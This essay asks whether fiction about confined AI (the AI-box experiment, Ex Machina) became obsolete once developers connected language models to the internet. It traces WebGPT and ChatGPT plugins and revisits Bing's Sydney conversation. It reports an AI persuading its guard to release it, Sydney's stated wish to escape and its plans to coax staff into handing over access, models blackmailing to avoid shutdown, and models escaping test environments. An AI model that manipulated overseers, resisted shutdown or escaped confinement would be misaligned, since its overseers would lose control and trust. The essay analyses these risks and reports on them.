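# Did Putting Language Models Online Make Fiction About Confined AI Obsolete?

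## How stories of confined AIs work, and what it would mean for them to be obsolete

Confinement fiction, or boxed-AI fiction, is science fiction in which people keep an artificial intelligence cut off from the outside world and the AI tries to get out, usually by manipulating the person who guards it. The corresponding idea in AI safety research is boxing, a proposal to make a dangerous AI safe by restricting its contact with the world. For instance, developers could run it on an isolated computer and let it exchange typed messages with one trusted person.

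After 2022, once chatbots were in wide use and companies had started connecting them to the internet, people began to ask whether these stories were out of date. These chatbots run on language models, AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text and that produce text and now also operate software. Tool access lets a model act through other software, such as a browser, an email account or a program that runs code. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction between them. Developers still use something like the old box when they run a model in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, but they typically do this for a test or a particular task and then release the model anyway.

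By February 2023 this had led at least one supporter of boxing to give up on it. In *Boxing might work but we wont use it* (2023), a researcher explained that the technical case still looked good, because developers could combine independent safeguards and even a superintelligent AI would know little about them from inside its confinement. But the researcher no longer believed that anyone would bother to confine an AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had just put what appeared to be GPT-4 into Bing with direct internet access, and software libraries such as Langchain let anybody who could afford a few graphics processors do much the same with an open-source model.

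Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a similar story in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. Yudkowsky has argued since the early 2000s that superintelligent AI would be extremely dangerous. The two recall that fifteen years earlier, sceptics used to tell them that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. They now call the idea that laboratories might box their AIs "rather quaint".

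### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky had argued for years against keeping an AI in a box, and his best-known argument was a game. His 2002 page describing it opens with an imagined exchange. One person suggests keeping the AI in sealed hardware with a single communications channel to its programmers. The other replies that a mind far beyond the human level would talk its keepers into letting it out. The first cannot see how, since a person can always say no. They agree to test this in a private chat lasting at least two hours, with one playing the AI and the other playing the guard, whom Yudkowsky calls the "gatekeeper". If the guard holds out, the AI player pays a small sum.

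Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean that July, with $20. According to his later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, both men let him out.

Those two games had almost no rules beyond the minimum time and a promise of secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote the fuller protocol afterwards, and says he had voluntarily followed the AI player's half of it. Under the protocol, the AI player may promise the guard anything inside the fiction but nothing outside it, which rules out real bribes. Tricking the guard into typing "You are out" does not count, because the guard has to decide to release the AI. The guard may argue, refuse to argue, or drop out of character, but must keep talking until the time is up and may not make demands that the game cannot simulate. If the guard asks for a cure for cancer, the players assume that the AI has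 provided one, and if the guard wants a week to think, they assume that the week has already passed.

Neither player may afterwards reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason is that people who read how a guard gave way would say they would never have fallen for it. The secrecy prevents that reaction, but it also leaves outsiders unable to judge what happened.

People then began offering him much larger sums, in the thousands of dollars, if he could talk his way out. His condition for playing had been that people were sincerely convinced no AI could persuade them, and he had the impression that these people were only curious. He played three more games anyway, after checking that his opponents could afford to lose. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started losing. His overall record was three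 wins and two losses. He has said only that he used no clever trick and "did it the hard way".

The wins support a fairly narrow conclusion. Each guard had claimed that no words could persuade them to open the box, and one honest release refutes that claim for the guard who made it. It should also make other people less sure that they would refuse, since the persuader was an ordinary human with a few hours and a keyboard, and a real superintelligence might have years. The third win is probably the strongest evidence, because by Yudkowsky's account that guard gave up real money by opening the box.

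But a guard in a game risks only ten dollars and an evening, and may be more willing to consider a strange argument than one who believes the world depends on the answer. A guard might even have let the AI out as a favour, thinking that a reported escape would make people take AI risk more seriously. The ban on real-world inducements should rule out that appeal, and Yudkowsky denies cheating, but nobody else can check because the transcripts are secret.

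Five games with one AI player also don't give a success rate. The two losses might reflect the higher stakes, a different sort of opponent, or chance. The stakes themselves are slightly uncertain. In the supplement to the 2025 book, Yudkowsky recalls betting nothing against a guard's $20, but on the 2002 page he is the one who would have to pay. Other players have since reported results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage claimed two wins, one as guard and one as the AI, and thought that getting out was much easier than most people assume. Yudkowsky calls his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

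### Ex Machina

Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014) has the same basic structure as the game, and it shows what a storyteller has to add to make the guard's surrender believable.

Caleb Smith, a programmer at a search-engine company called Blue Book, wins a staff lottery for a week at the remote home of the company's founder, Nathan Bateman. He gets a keycard that opens only some doors, and signs a sweeping non-disclosure agreement. Nathan then introduces him to Ava, a robot with a woman's face and a visibly mechanical body, who has never left her room. Caleb later learns, during a power cut, that he may not use the phone. His job is to decide whether Ava is conscious. In a standard Turing test, the examiner cannot see whether he is talking to a machine. Nathan is sure Ava would pass that test, and wants to know whether Caleb will believe she has a mind even when he can see that she is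 a machine.

Ava and Caleb talk through glass in a series of sessions. By complaining that he learns about her while she learns nothing about him, Ava gets Caleb to tell her that he is single, has no siblings and lost his parents in a car crash at fifteen. Power cuts keep interrupting the cameras, and during the first one they share, she warns him not to trust Nathan. She later admits that she causes the cuts by overloading the system through her charging plates. She puts on a dress, suggests a date at a busy city intersection and tells Caleb that his expressions show he is attracted to her. Then she asks what will happen to her if she fails his test, and why anyone should have the power to switch her off. Nathan unintentionally helps her by revealing that he plans a newer model and that the upgrade will erase her memories.

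Caleb gets Nathan drunk, takes his keycard and reprograms the security system so that a power cut will open the doors instead of locking them. Nathan has hidden a battery-powered camera in Ava's room and heard her and Caleb plotting. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript, *Ex Machina (2014)*, Nathan confronts Caleb and tells him that Ava was "a rat in a maze" and that Caleb was her one way out. The lottery was a pretence. Nathan had used Caleb's search history to choose him as a young man with a conscience, no family and no girlfriend. Nathan explains this too late to stop the plan, because Caleb has already reprogrammed the doors.

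Ava walks out and kills Nathan with the help of Kyoko, a second robot he keeps as a servant. She covers her body with skin from earlier models, leaves Caleb locked inside, and departs in the helicopter that was coming for him. According to Den of Geek's *Why Alex Garland Changed the Ex Machina Ending*, Garland wrote a scene in which she must pass for human with the pilot, the last person who might have stopped her, but removed it.

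In his 2015 interviews, Garland mostly did not treat the film as a warning about AI, though many viewers did. Speaking to Tasha Robinson (2015) for *Alex Garland is fine with not having answers for Ex Machina’s questions*, he put the horror "with people" and compared AIs to children, whom parents hope will outlive them. "All I can say is I'm with Ava," he said in Scene Creek's *Alex Garland Talks Allegiances and A.I. in Ex Machina*. In Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots*, he accepted that AI was potentially dangerous, as nuclear power is, but held that sentient machines would have rights and that their makers should not try to control them. He also guessed that the AI films of the time were really about surveillance. Surveillance is part of Ex Machina's plot too, since Nathan made Ava's mind from Blue Book's search data and taught her facial expressions by secretly switching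 on the world's phone cameras. In Time's *Ex Machina Director Alex Garland May Be Summer’s Most Inventive Filmmaker*, Garland said he worried about technology companies having power without meaningful oversight.

In SlashFilm's *Alex Garland And Oscar Isaac Explain And Dissect The Ending*, Garland also describes Nathan as a man resolved to keep building machines until one outsmarts him, and Oscar Isaac, who plays Nathan, says the real experiment was whether this one would escape. If so, Nathan built the glass room as a test that a machine could pass only by getting out, which is far from what advocates of boxing had in mind.

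### The five parts of a confinement story

The game and the film share five parts: the wall, the guard, persuasion, dependence and escape. Each has a function in the plot and involves an assumption about how developers or ordinary people behave.

Confinement gives the AI in these stories a motive. Without it, Ava in *Ex Machina* would not need Caleb, and the audience would have no reason to wonder why she is kind to him. The stories assume that developers begin by isolating a powerful AI, so that letting it out takes a special decision. Yudkowsky and Soares think the economic incentives were always against this. They point out that an AI whose computers were buried in a dozen metres of concrete would be safe but useless, because people build AI to affect the world. An AI that can read a customer's email and use the web makes more money for its developer than one that cannot.

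When an AI has a single guard, one conversation can decide whether it gets out. Yudkowsky's protocol therefore specifies one guard, not a committee, who may not consult friends and is assumed to have both the right and the ability to open the box. He concedes that a real AI might do better to work on a night janitor with a cellphone, but says that would test lax security rather than persuasion. Garland divides the guard's role between Nathan, who has the authority to release Ava, and Caleb, who has only the opportunity, and Ava gets out through Caleb. Both versions need a person who pays close attention to the AI and knows that he stands between it and the world. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can fill that position now, since commercial use produces far more interactions than people can monitor.

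Most of the action in these stories is persuasion. They assume that an intelligent adult can be talked round even when forewarned. In the game, the guard knows from the start that the AI wants to get out. Caleb is suspicious too, and asks Nathan whether he programmed Ava to flirt with him to cloud his judgement, but she still talks him round. The stories also assume that the AI has a goal of its own and chooses its words to reach it. The first assumption could be true without the second, because people might be highly persuadable by an AI that doesn't want to escape.

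Dependence explains why the guard doesn't just walk away. Here it means emotional or practical reliance on an AI that leaves a person or institution unwilling or unable to do without it. Onlookers objected that the guard in Yudkowsky's games could simply ignore the AI; one wrote on a web forum that he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other pages. Yudkowsky answers with a rule that the guard must stay engaged. Garland instead has Nathan look for someone lonely, on the assumption that only an unusually isolated person in an unusually isolated place would become attached to a machine.

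Yudkowsky and Soares describe a practical form of dependence that does not require loneliness. Suppose the AI may speak to only one person, Alice, and her employers hope to get miraculous new technology through her. Alice will then have to carry out many steps that she does not understand, which lets the AI act in the physical world through her. The AI may do this without ever charming or deceiving her, because her employers' desire for the results is enough.

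Escape ends the plot and, in the film, changes the meaning of everything before it, because viewers learn whether Ava's affection for Caleb was sincere only when she leaves him behind. A story with this ending requires an AI that wants to leave and a single, recognisable moment when it does. Ava has one body, so she is out once it is in the helicopter. Software has no such moment, and Yudkowsky seems to have seen the difficulty in 2002. Under his protocol, a guard who allows the AI an "input-only" internet connection, which can still request web pages, has not yet lost, although he adds that a real AI could obviously use it to escape. Companies later offered web access of roughly this kind as a product feature.

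### Three senses of "obsolete"

The charge that such stories are obsolete can mean three things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

A story is obsolete as a prediction if people ended up choosing a different arrangement from the one it depicts. The sealed computer with one trained gatekeeper is obsolete in this sense, as the release of Bing's chatbot in February 2023 shows. It is less clear who predicted that arrangement. In the dialogue on Yudkowsky's page, the other speaker proposes the box, and by his and Soares's account, the sceptics forecast that developers would be careful. Yudkowsky argued that the box would fail if anyone used it, which doesn't mean he expected anyone to.

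A story is obsolete as a warning when its lesson no longer applies to anybody's situation. "Do not rely on one person to keep a superhuman talker locked up" may be such a lesson. It can be true even if nobody relies on such a person, but then it has no practical use. Whether a story is obsolete therefore depends largely on how broadly one states its lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares state it very broadly: any channel through which an AI can affect the world is a channel through which it can do things people don't want. That applies to a model with an email account at least as well as to a model in a vault. But the broad version no longer needs a wall or a guard, so someone who falls back on it is defending an argument more than a story. People can also reject the warning for different reasons. The researcher who gave up on boxing in 2023 thought that the prediction had failed and that the box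 might well have held if anyone had used it.

A story about a confined AI becomes obsolete as drama when it no longer holds its audience. In *Ex Machina*, Caleb comes out of his first session with Ava amazed, and a viewer who talks to a chatbot every day might find it hard to share his amazement at a machine that can hold a conversation. Whether that spoils the film depends on what held viewers in the first place. A reviewer in The Conversation complained in 2015 that Garland had sacrificed argument to drama, and that the drama came from a male fear of a woman who fights back, with the AI incidental. If that is right, the film's appeal never depended on a forecast about laboratories, and a wrong forecast would not weaken it. The same reviewer thought that AI of the kind shown in the film was still a very long way off, a judgement that has not held up for fluent conversation.

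## Why language models were connected to the internet instead of being confined

Developers extended what their models could reach a little at a time, without ever making a single decision to abandon confinement. They usually did it so that the models would give better answers or do more for customers, and each time they could argue that the model was too weak to do much damage. OpenAI's steps are the easiest to follow because the company explained most of them in public.

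### WebGPT

In December 2021, OpenAI researchers described a version of GPT-3, the company's 2020 large language model, that could search the web. An ordinary language model answers from its training data, so its information goes out of date and readers can't easily tell where a claim came from. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tried to fix both problems by giving the model a text-only browser.

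At each step the model received a written summary containing the question, the text of the current page and a few other details. It had to respond with one command from a short list, which let it search Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, scroll, go back, look for a phrase on the page, or save a passage as a reference. The browser carried out the command and produced a new summary, which was the model's only record of earlier steps. When the model stopped browsing or reached its limit (100 actions in the main tests), it wrote an answer from the passages it had saved.

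The model learned to copy people who used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, most from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model scored highest. Human judges preferred its answers 56% of the time over those of the people it had learned to copy, and 69% of the time over the most popular Reddit answers.

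WebGPT had live access to the web during both training and use, and the researchers considered the risks. They gave the example of a model that could fill in web forms, which might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source to quote. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so it would probably strengthen this one if the model ever tried it, even if no human had demonstrated it. But WebGPT could only send searches and follow existing links, so the researchers thought the risk was very low.

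They added that a capable enough system could turn this kind of limited access into something greater, citing a science-fiction novel, Max Harms's *Crystal Society* (2016). They thought that as models became more capable, developers should have to meet a higher burden of proof before connecting them to the web, even in training, and they suggested "tripwire tests" to catch a model exploiting its access. So the people who connected GPT-3 to the web knew about the worries that fiction had raised, but thought those worries applied to some later and much stronger system.

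Nakano and colleagues wanted WebGPT to give answers that people could check, since judging whether a source supports a claim is much easier than judging the claim from scratch. Commercial pressure doesn't explain the project very well. They thank two safety researchers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, for suggesting it, and a project lead later wrote on a web forum that the motive had been to make models more truthful and to find ways of supervising them as they improve.

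### Bing's chatbot and the ChatGPT plugins

ChatGPT could not reach the internet when OpenAI released it in late 2022, though many users thought it could. In *Misconceptions about large language models*, the programmer Simon Willison writes that he saw many people paste in a web address and ask for a summary, and that ChatGPT's replies looked as if it had read the page.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could search the web, appeared in February 2023 and soon became notorious for threatening some of its users. On 23 March OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services. Until then ChatGPT had relied on training data that ended in 2021. ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023) says the change put ChatGPT on a par with the new Bing. In *ChatGPT plugins*, published on the day of the launch, Willison (2023) guessed that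 the feature could create or wipe out a thousand startups.

To make a plugin, a company described the requests its service would accept, and OpenAI added this description to the text that ChatGPT received at the start of a conversation. If the user then asked for something the service could do, the model could write a request to it and use the reply. Users chose which plugins to switch on. The twelve outside partners at launch included Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier. Zapier links other applications together, and *What Did OpenAI Do This Week?* (2023), a newsletter, reported that its plugin gave access to more than 50,000 actions, including searching, updating and writing, in over 5,000 applications.

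OpenAI gave its reasons in the announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*. A language model by itself can only produce text, so something else has to carry out any useful instructions it writes. Plugins would let the model carry them out when a user asked. They would also give it information too recent, personal or specific to be in its training data. Users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out. OpenAI also preferred to release products gradually and learn about their risks from real use, so it saw a limited launch as part of its safety work.

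OpenAI's testers found that, without safeguards, ChatGPT plugins could send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. They also found ways to use plugins for prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the model will read. OpenAI therefore gave access to a small group first. It also built two plugins of its own, a web browser and a code runner, and restricted both. The browser could only make GET requests, which fetch pages, so it could not submit forms. The code runner let ChatGPT write and run programs in a sandbox with no internet access. OpenAI admitted that blocking internet access made the code runner less useful, but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

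The next day davidad (2023), a researcher who posts under that name, compared two of these decisions. OpenAI had isolated the code runner so that AI-written code could not directly affect the real world, but it had also partnered with Zapier so that the same chatbot could take 50,000 different actions in the real world.

One person replied that the model had no goals and wasn't an agent, so connecting it was dangerous only in the way that a self-driving car is dangerous. Someone answered that a model without goals can still simulate characters that have them, and gave Bing's threats as an example. Another person thought there was a 40% chance that users would find a way to run code through Zapier within a couple of weeks. Another asked what plugins added, since programmers could already buy direct access to OpenAI's models and connect them to any software they liked. That is a good question,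 but OpenAI had also adapted the model to use plugins, which probably made it better at using tools than a programmer's improvised version.

There is a reasonable case for treating code and Zapier differently, because a program can do almost anything, whereas a Zapier action comes from a fixed list and happens in an application the user has chosen to connect. But a list of 50,000 actions is too long for anyone to think through properly. The decision also sits awkwardly with OpenAI's earlier reasoning about WebGPT. In December 2021 its researchers thought web access was safe because the model could not fill in a form, yet fifteen months later a more capable model could write to thousands of applications.

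### Agents and 1.2 billion users

In 2025 developers moved from letting chatbots consult other software to selling agents that use it to do work. That October, at its developer conference, OpenAI announced a way for outside applications to run inside ChatGPT, a kit for building agents, and the general release of its programming agent, Codex, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI sets SDKs for app integrations, agentic AI building blocks*. By then Microsoft and Apple were promoting AI that could see a customer's email, photos and calendar. In a note to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote CNN's finding that Apple's customers seemed to have no way to keep their data from its AI except by not using its features.

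The number of users grew just as quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on stage that 100 million people a week had used ChatGPT in 2023 and that more than 800 million were using it by October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). In 2026 OpenAI reported over 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million subscribers, and over 2 million people a week using Codex. The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users in late July 2026, seven months after OpenAI had hoped to reach that number.

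By the end of September, ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users. The Chinese news report 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) also gives OpenAI's figures for its work products: 2.5 million businesses were customers, and more than 35 million people a week used Codex or a product called ChatGPT Work. These are the company's own numbers, and a weekly user may have asked only one question. The 35 million are about 3% of all weekly users, which suggests that most people still talk to the model rather than give it jobs to do. Even so, they far outnumber the one trained guard a confined AI would have.

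### The argument that nobody would have kept the box

This history is the main evidence that fiction about confined AI is obsolete as prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it had to turn out this way, for reasons of usefulness and competition.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a powerful AI is dangerous for the same reason it is useful. Asking a sealed-off AI to invent a new technology lets it affect the world, because people will build what it designs. The company could try to check that the design does what the AI claims and nothing else, but they compare this to inspecting a machine built by aliens who have a strong incentive to trick you. So in their example, Alice, the AI's only contact, ends up as its "arms and legs".

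They complain that people often mistake this for a claim about manipulation. They think a sufficiently smart AI could probably talk Alice into something, but their argument also holds if she is incorruptible. If they are right, the confinement stories are wrong about where the danger lies as well as about what companies would do, since they depend so much on whether the guard gives in.

The argument is strong for a superintelligence whose work nobody can check, but weaker where checking is easy. Max Tegmark, an MIT researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has pointed out that verifying a mathematical proof is much easier than finding one. A sealed AI that produced only proofs, which a simple program could verify, would be useful to mathematicians, and no Alice would have to take its work on trust.

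Another proposal, from a forum commenter, was to train a model on data with nothing about humans or computers, keep it in a sandbox, and have people inspect the art and games it made before selling them. The commenter accepted this would earn less than a model that knew about people and could use the internet. Others doubted that a model could make anything valuable from such data, and suspected it would infer that humans existed anyway.

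Arrangements between complete confinement and open internet access give up some usefulness for some safety. They are hard to promote because customers can usually buy a more useful product instead.

The early history of ChatGPT fits the Alice argument rather well. Before plugins, the chatbot could only write, but it affected the world through people who pasted its code into their computers and followed its advice, as one reply to davidad observed. In effect, plugins replaced Alice with software. ChatGPT had never been in anything like the box the old sceptics described, even in the months when it had no internet access, because it was talking to the general public.

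The argument from competition is that a company that kept its AI tightly constrained would lose to one that did not. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a less cautious developer's AI would then decide the future. They add that smaller developers tend to connect each new model to every tool they can find as soon as it is released, so one careful company could not keep everyone's AI constrained.

Events partly support this. OpenAI was not the first to do most of these things. Facebook's AI laboratory had published work on a language model with access to a search engine about six months before WebGPT, and OpenAI's plugins announcement listed several other systems, including GopherCite and LaMDA, as precedents. ChatGPT got its browser about six weeks after Bing's chatbot appeared. But no leading developer tried keeping its models confined while its rivals connected theirs, so nobody has measured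 how much confinement would have set a developer back. Governments can also change the competition. If every developer had faced the same rule against connecting its models, none would have lost ground by obeying it. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this when they say that AI will spread through the economy "absent a radical change of course".

### Whether there was anything to let out

Soon after WebGPT's release, people on AI risk forums disagreed about whether OpenAI had let an AI out of the box, which usually meant giving it contact with the open internet. Some said there was nothing to let out, because OpenAI had not yet built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do whatever a human can, and that nobody should be surprised by what OpenAI did with smaller models. Others objected that GPT-3 was certainly an AI, and a fairly general one, since it could hold a conversation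 about almost anything even if it couldn't drive a car.

One commenter gave a more technical answer, about how secure the remaining restriction was. WebGPT could fetch pages but not submit anything. By convention, fetching a page changes nothing on the website, but many sites ignore this. The commenter recalled that browsers had stopped loading links in advance so aggressively partly because doing so kept logging users out, deleting files and banning people. The commenter concluded more broadly that the kind of organisation that would build AGI does not practise boxing, and that anyone who talks about boxing should admit it.

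The argument resumed when a critic described WebGPT as roughly reinforcement learning on the internet, and about the worst direction for AI research in terms of immediate risks. Critics were worried about the habit of leaving models unconfined, though they generally did not think GPT-3 was dangerous with a browser. Many plans for making advanced AI safe involve containing a system that may not share human goals and using it for safety research. One critic argued that if OpenAI considered containment too burdensome now, the same attitude would be disastrous later.

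A defender of WebGPT who had discussed the project with the team thought that banning internet access would give up a lot of usefulness for little safety, and that it was better to have less capable models doing more useful things. The defender had judged the case for risk to be very weak, and believed the team would probably have dropped the project if the case had been strong. The defender thought WebGPT accounted for less than a thousandth of the risk from OpenAI's work, while a critic thought 1% was a better starting guess because the project was using 4–5% of the company's research staff.

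The participants also used "boxing" to mean two things. One was locking up a finished AI that may have hostile goals, as happens in the stories. The other was keeping a model offline during training so that it is less likely to turn out badly. Much of the objection to WebGPT was about training, which confinement fiction rarely deals with because its AIs are usually finished before the plot begins. Even Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that developers do not give AIs internet access during training, although WebGPT had it.

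Both sides could be right about 2021, since GPT-3 with a browser was harmless, as far as anyone knows, and it also set a pattern. But "there is no AGI yet" is a weak answer in the long run because it doesn't specify when developers should start confining their models. The WebGPT paper had proposed a better standard, a burden of proof that grows with capability. The releases of the next five years suggest that commercial developers mostly treated greater capability as a reason to connect their models to more things.

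### Whether safety writers discouraged boxing

After ChatGPT plugins launched, one forum commenter blamed the safety community for the lack of confinement. In this account, Yudkowsky warned that AI would kill everyone, and optimists suggested putting it in a box. He convinced them that the box would not work, so nobody bothered to build one in the 2020s, and safety people were appalled. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had been right about the box, but that if safety writers had campaigned for it anyway, Bing's chatbot and ChatGPT plugins might have arrived a year or two later, or never. The commenter found it strange to complain that companies had not done something nobody had asked them to do.

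Several people agreed. The commenter who had suggested selling a sandboxed model's art and games said that safety researchers had dismissed the idea because it would fail against the most superhuman systems, but that some came round to it months later, after seeing what companies were doing. Another objected to the habit of rejecting imperfect safeguards, which can still slow things down or give a warning. Someone else said containment might handicap a superior opponent the way removing pieces handicaps the chess program Stockfish. It would beat him every time without its queen, but he could usually win if it lost its rooks as well.

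One person replied that OpenAI and its competitors would probably have resisted, because they wanted the most capable products they could get and boxing works against that, but still called the missing campaign the community's largest failure so far. Another disputed the history, saying people had broadly agreed that a box would not hold an improving AI for long, but never that boxing was useless in the meantime, when it might gain a few months or even years.

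The documents give little evidence that safety writers persuaded developers not to confine their models. Nakano and colleagues justified connecting their model by saying that it was too weak and its access too narrow to be dangerous. They did not say that confinement was futile, and if anything they wanted more caution as models improved. OpenAI likewise justified plugins by citing their usefulness and safeguards.

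The charge that nobody applied any pressure is harder to dismiss. The WebGPT team included people who took arguments about risk seriously, and the project's defender thought such arguments would have been unusually likely to influence the decision to train the model. A campaign for confinement might therefore have had some effect in 2021. By March 2023 OpenAI had a hugely popular product and Microsoft had already connected a similar one to the internet, so I doubt that forum posts would have changed much.

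Tegmark took the complaint to a larger audience in a podcast released in April 2023. According to a listener's summary, he said AI developers were violating every reasonable safety norm. He said they had taught AI systems to write code, which researchers had advised against because it would help those systems create other software. Social media companies had built systems that could manipulate people. Developers had also given the most advanced models internet access, as with Bing's chatbot, and let AIs prompt and improve one another, as in AutoGPT, a program that has a language model write its own instructions.

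He didn't propose confining models again. His institute had just called for a six-month halt to training models more sophisticated than GPT-4, and he thought enough public pressure could make governments see an uncontrolled model as bad for everybody. He also thought an AI was much more likely to do harm by accident, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, than out of a wish to hurt people. On that view, connecting a model to the world is risky even if it isn't trying to escape.

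### The walls that remained

Developers did keep some restrictions. In January 2026, almost three years after the plugins launch, Willison (2026) reported in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* that programs running in ChatGPT's code sandbox still could not make general connections to the internet. They could, however, install extra software packages through a controlled internal channel, and a separate tool could download files from certain public addresses. In 2023 OpenAI had described strict controls and mentioned no such exceptions, so the company seems to have loosened the restrictions as the product became more useful.

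This counts against the strongest version of the claim that companies will never accept the drawbacks of isolation. OpenAI accepted some for years, in a product with hundreds of millions of users, because it didn't want AI-written code to have unintended effects. But the sandbox doesn't confine the model the way the glass room confines Ava. It contains the programs the model writes, and lasts for a conversation. The model runs elsewhere, and can search the web or use connected applications while its code stays offline.

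Even these smaller barriers are not very reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people regularly break the limits that developers put on AI-run code, and cite two studies from 2024. One showed how an attacker could steal a user's chat history without direct access to GPT-4. The other found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks for building on language models, and 19 of them let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Both studies concerned human attackers, but in 2026 some models got out of their test environments themselves.

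## What critics and novelists said of the old stories once chatbots were in use

On the evening of 14 February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, chatted for more than two hours with the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. He published the transcript with an article, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). Parts of the transcript read like confinement fiction, although the chatbot was not confined as the AIs in those stories are. Microsoft had opened it to a small group of testers and planned a wider release.

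### Sydney

Roose first asked about the chatbot's rules, and it replied that it was happy with them and trusted the team that had made them. He then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a personality that people repress. The chatbot replied that it wasn't sure it had one, since it was "just a chat mode". Roose asked it to imagine one anyway and to be as unfiltered as possible. It replied that its answer would not reflect its real self, then wrote that it was tired of its rules, of the Bing team and of being stuck in a chatbox. It also wrote that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive, and to "escape the chatbox".

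Roose kept asking the chatbot what it would do if it acted on these wishes. Several answers vanished as they appeared, apparently deleted by a Microsoft safety filter. According to his notes on the transcript, one explained how it would persuade bank employees to give up customer data and nuclear plant employees to hand over access codes. Confined AIs in fiction use the same method when they talk to someone who can let them out.

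The chatbot also made up three employees who had supposedly built it. When Roose couldn't find them on the companies' websites, it said they used false names with it and didn't want it to contact them outside the chatbox. Roose said it was unfair that the employees wanted to know about the chatbot but wouldn't even tell it their names. In *Ex Machina*, the AI, Ava, makes much the same complaint to Caleb, whereas here Roose made the complaint and the chatbot agreed.

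After about an hour, the chatbot told Roose that its real name was Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it during development, and that it was in love with him. He said he was happily married. It replied that he wasn't, and that he and his wife had just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner. He tried talking about films and programming languages, and finally asked for help buying a rake. It gave him sensible advice about rakes and then went back to asking whether he trusted and liked it. When he asked whether it had an ulterior motive, it wrote that it wanted only love from him.

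This has the long private conversation of a confinement scene, and an AI that complains about its restrictions and tries to win someone's affection. But unlike a guard, Roose had no power to release Sydney, and it never asked him to. He could have closed the browser window at any point, and he stayed because he was curious. Sydney's attempts at persuasion were also clumsy and failed. Roose pointed out that it could only write about hacking, not do it.

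He still had trouble sleeping afterwards. He had thought the main problem with such models was that they got facts wrong, but now he worried that they would learn to influence people and persuade some of them to do harm. This is the same fear as in the old stories, but about a product that anybody could soon use.

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that he was glad the conversation was happening in the open. "These are things that would be impossible to discover in the lab," he said. Supporters of boxing, by contrast, want developers to keep a system away from the public until they understand how it behaves. Scott also suspected that the length of the chat had contributed, and said the company might limit how long conversations could run.

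Roose accepted that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone. He suggested that his questions might have created a context in which strange answers were likely, or that the model might have drawn on science-fiction novels in which an AI seduces a human. A writer at Pirate Wires, a technology publication, thought Roose had more or less asked for a horror story and received one. A commentary in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports on harm from AI, compared the exchange to improvised comedy, where performers accept whatever premise a partner offers and build on it.

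If these explanations are right, the resemblance to fiction is poor evidence that the fiction predicted anything, because the stories may have helped to produce the scene. Melanie Mitchell, who studies human and machine intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, made a more general version of this point in an interview for *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025). She thinks models sometimes behave badly in tests because their training data contains stories about rogue AI, and they play the part. She also asked what difference it makes to the people affected whether a model feels threatened or is only acting out a role. The distinction seems to make little difference for safety, but it matters more for judging the fiction, since a story that shapes a machine's behaviour hasn't predicted that behaviour in the ordinary sense.

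### Whether the films showed the wrong kind of machine

In the next two years, several critics complained that films had misled people about AI, mostly by making it seem smarter than it was. John Scalzi, a novelist and former film critic, made this argument at length in 2024 in *Hollywood Totally Lied to Us About AI*. Google's AI had recently recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a small amount of rocks every day.

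Scalzi thinks the word "AI" covers two unrelated things, fictional characters and language models. Before computers could talk, filmmakers had no real artificial intelligence to copy, so they copied monsters. The Terminator is a golem that cannot depart from its instructions, the machines in *The Matrix* are vampires, and the AI in *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his operating system, is the statue Galatea brought to life. These characters think like people because the older characters they were based on did. A language model produces responses from patterns in a very large dataset. He gives the example of a scene in *Star Wars* where the robot C-3PO hides in a closet and lies to the soldiers who find him. Scalzi wrote that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was as polite as C-3PO but would use such a trick only if it was already in its data.

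The critic Nathan Rabin reached a similar verdict that September in *As the Megalopolis Fake Critical Blurbs Scandal Prove*, calling AI "stupid and goofy" and nothing like Skynet, the military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

Both were describing the chatbots of 2024, and their judgement has not held up well. Stone reported at the end of 2025 that models in experiments had used blackmail and corporate espionage to avoid being turned off. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of current AI methods, told Stone that many experiments show AI "having a sense of self-preservation". In 2026, some models got out of their test environments. Scalzi's qualification also concedes a lot, because if a model can use any trick in its data, it can use those in the decades of stories about lying machines that the data includes.

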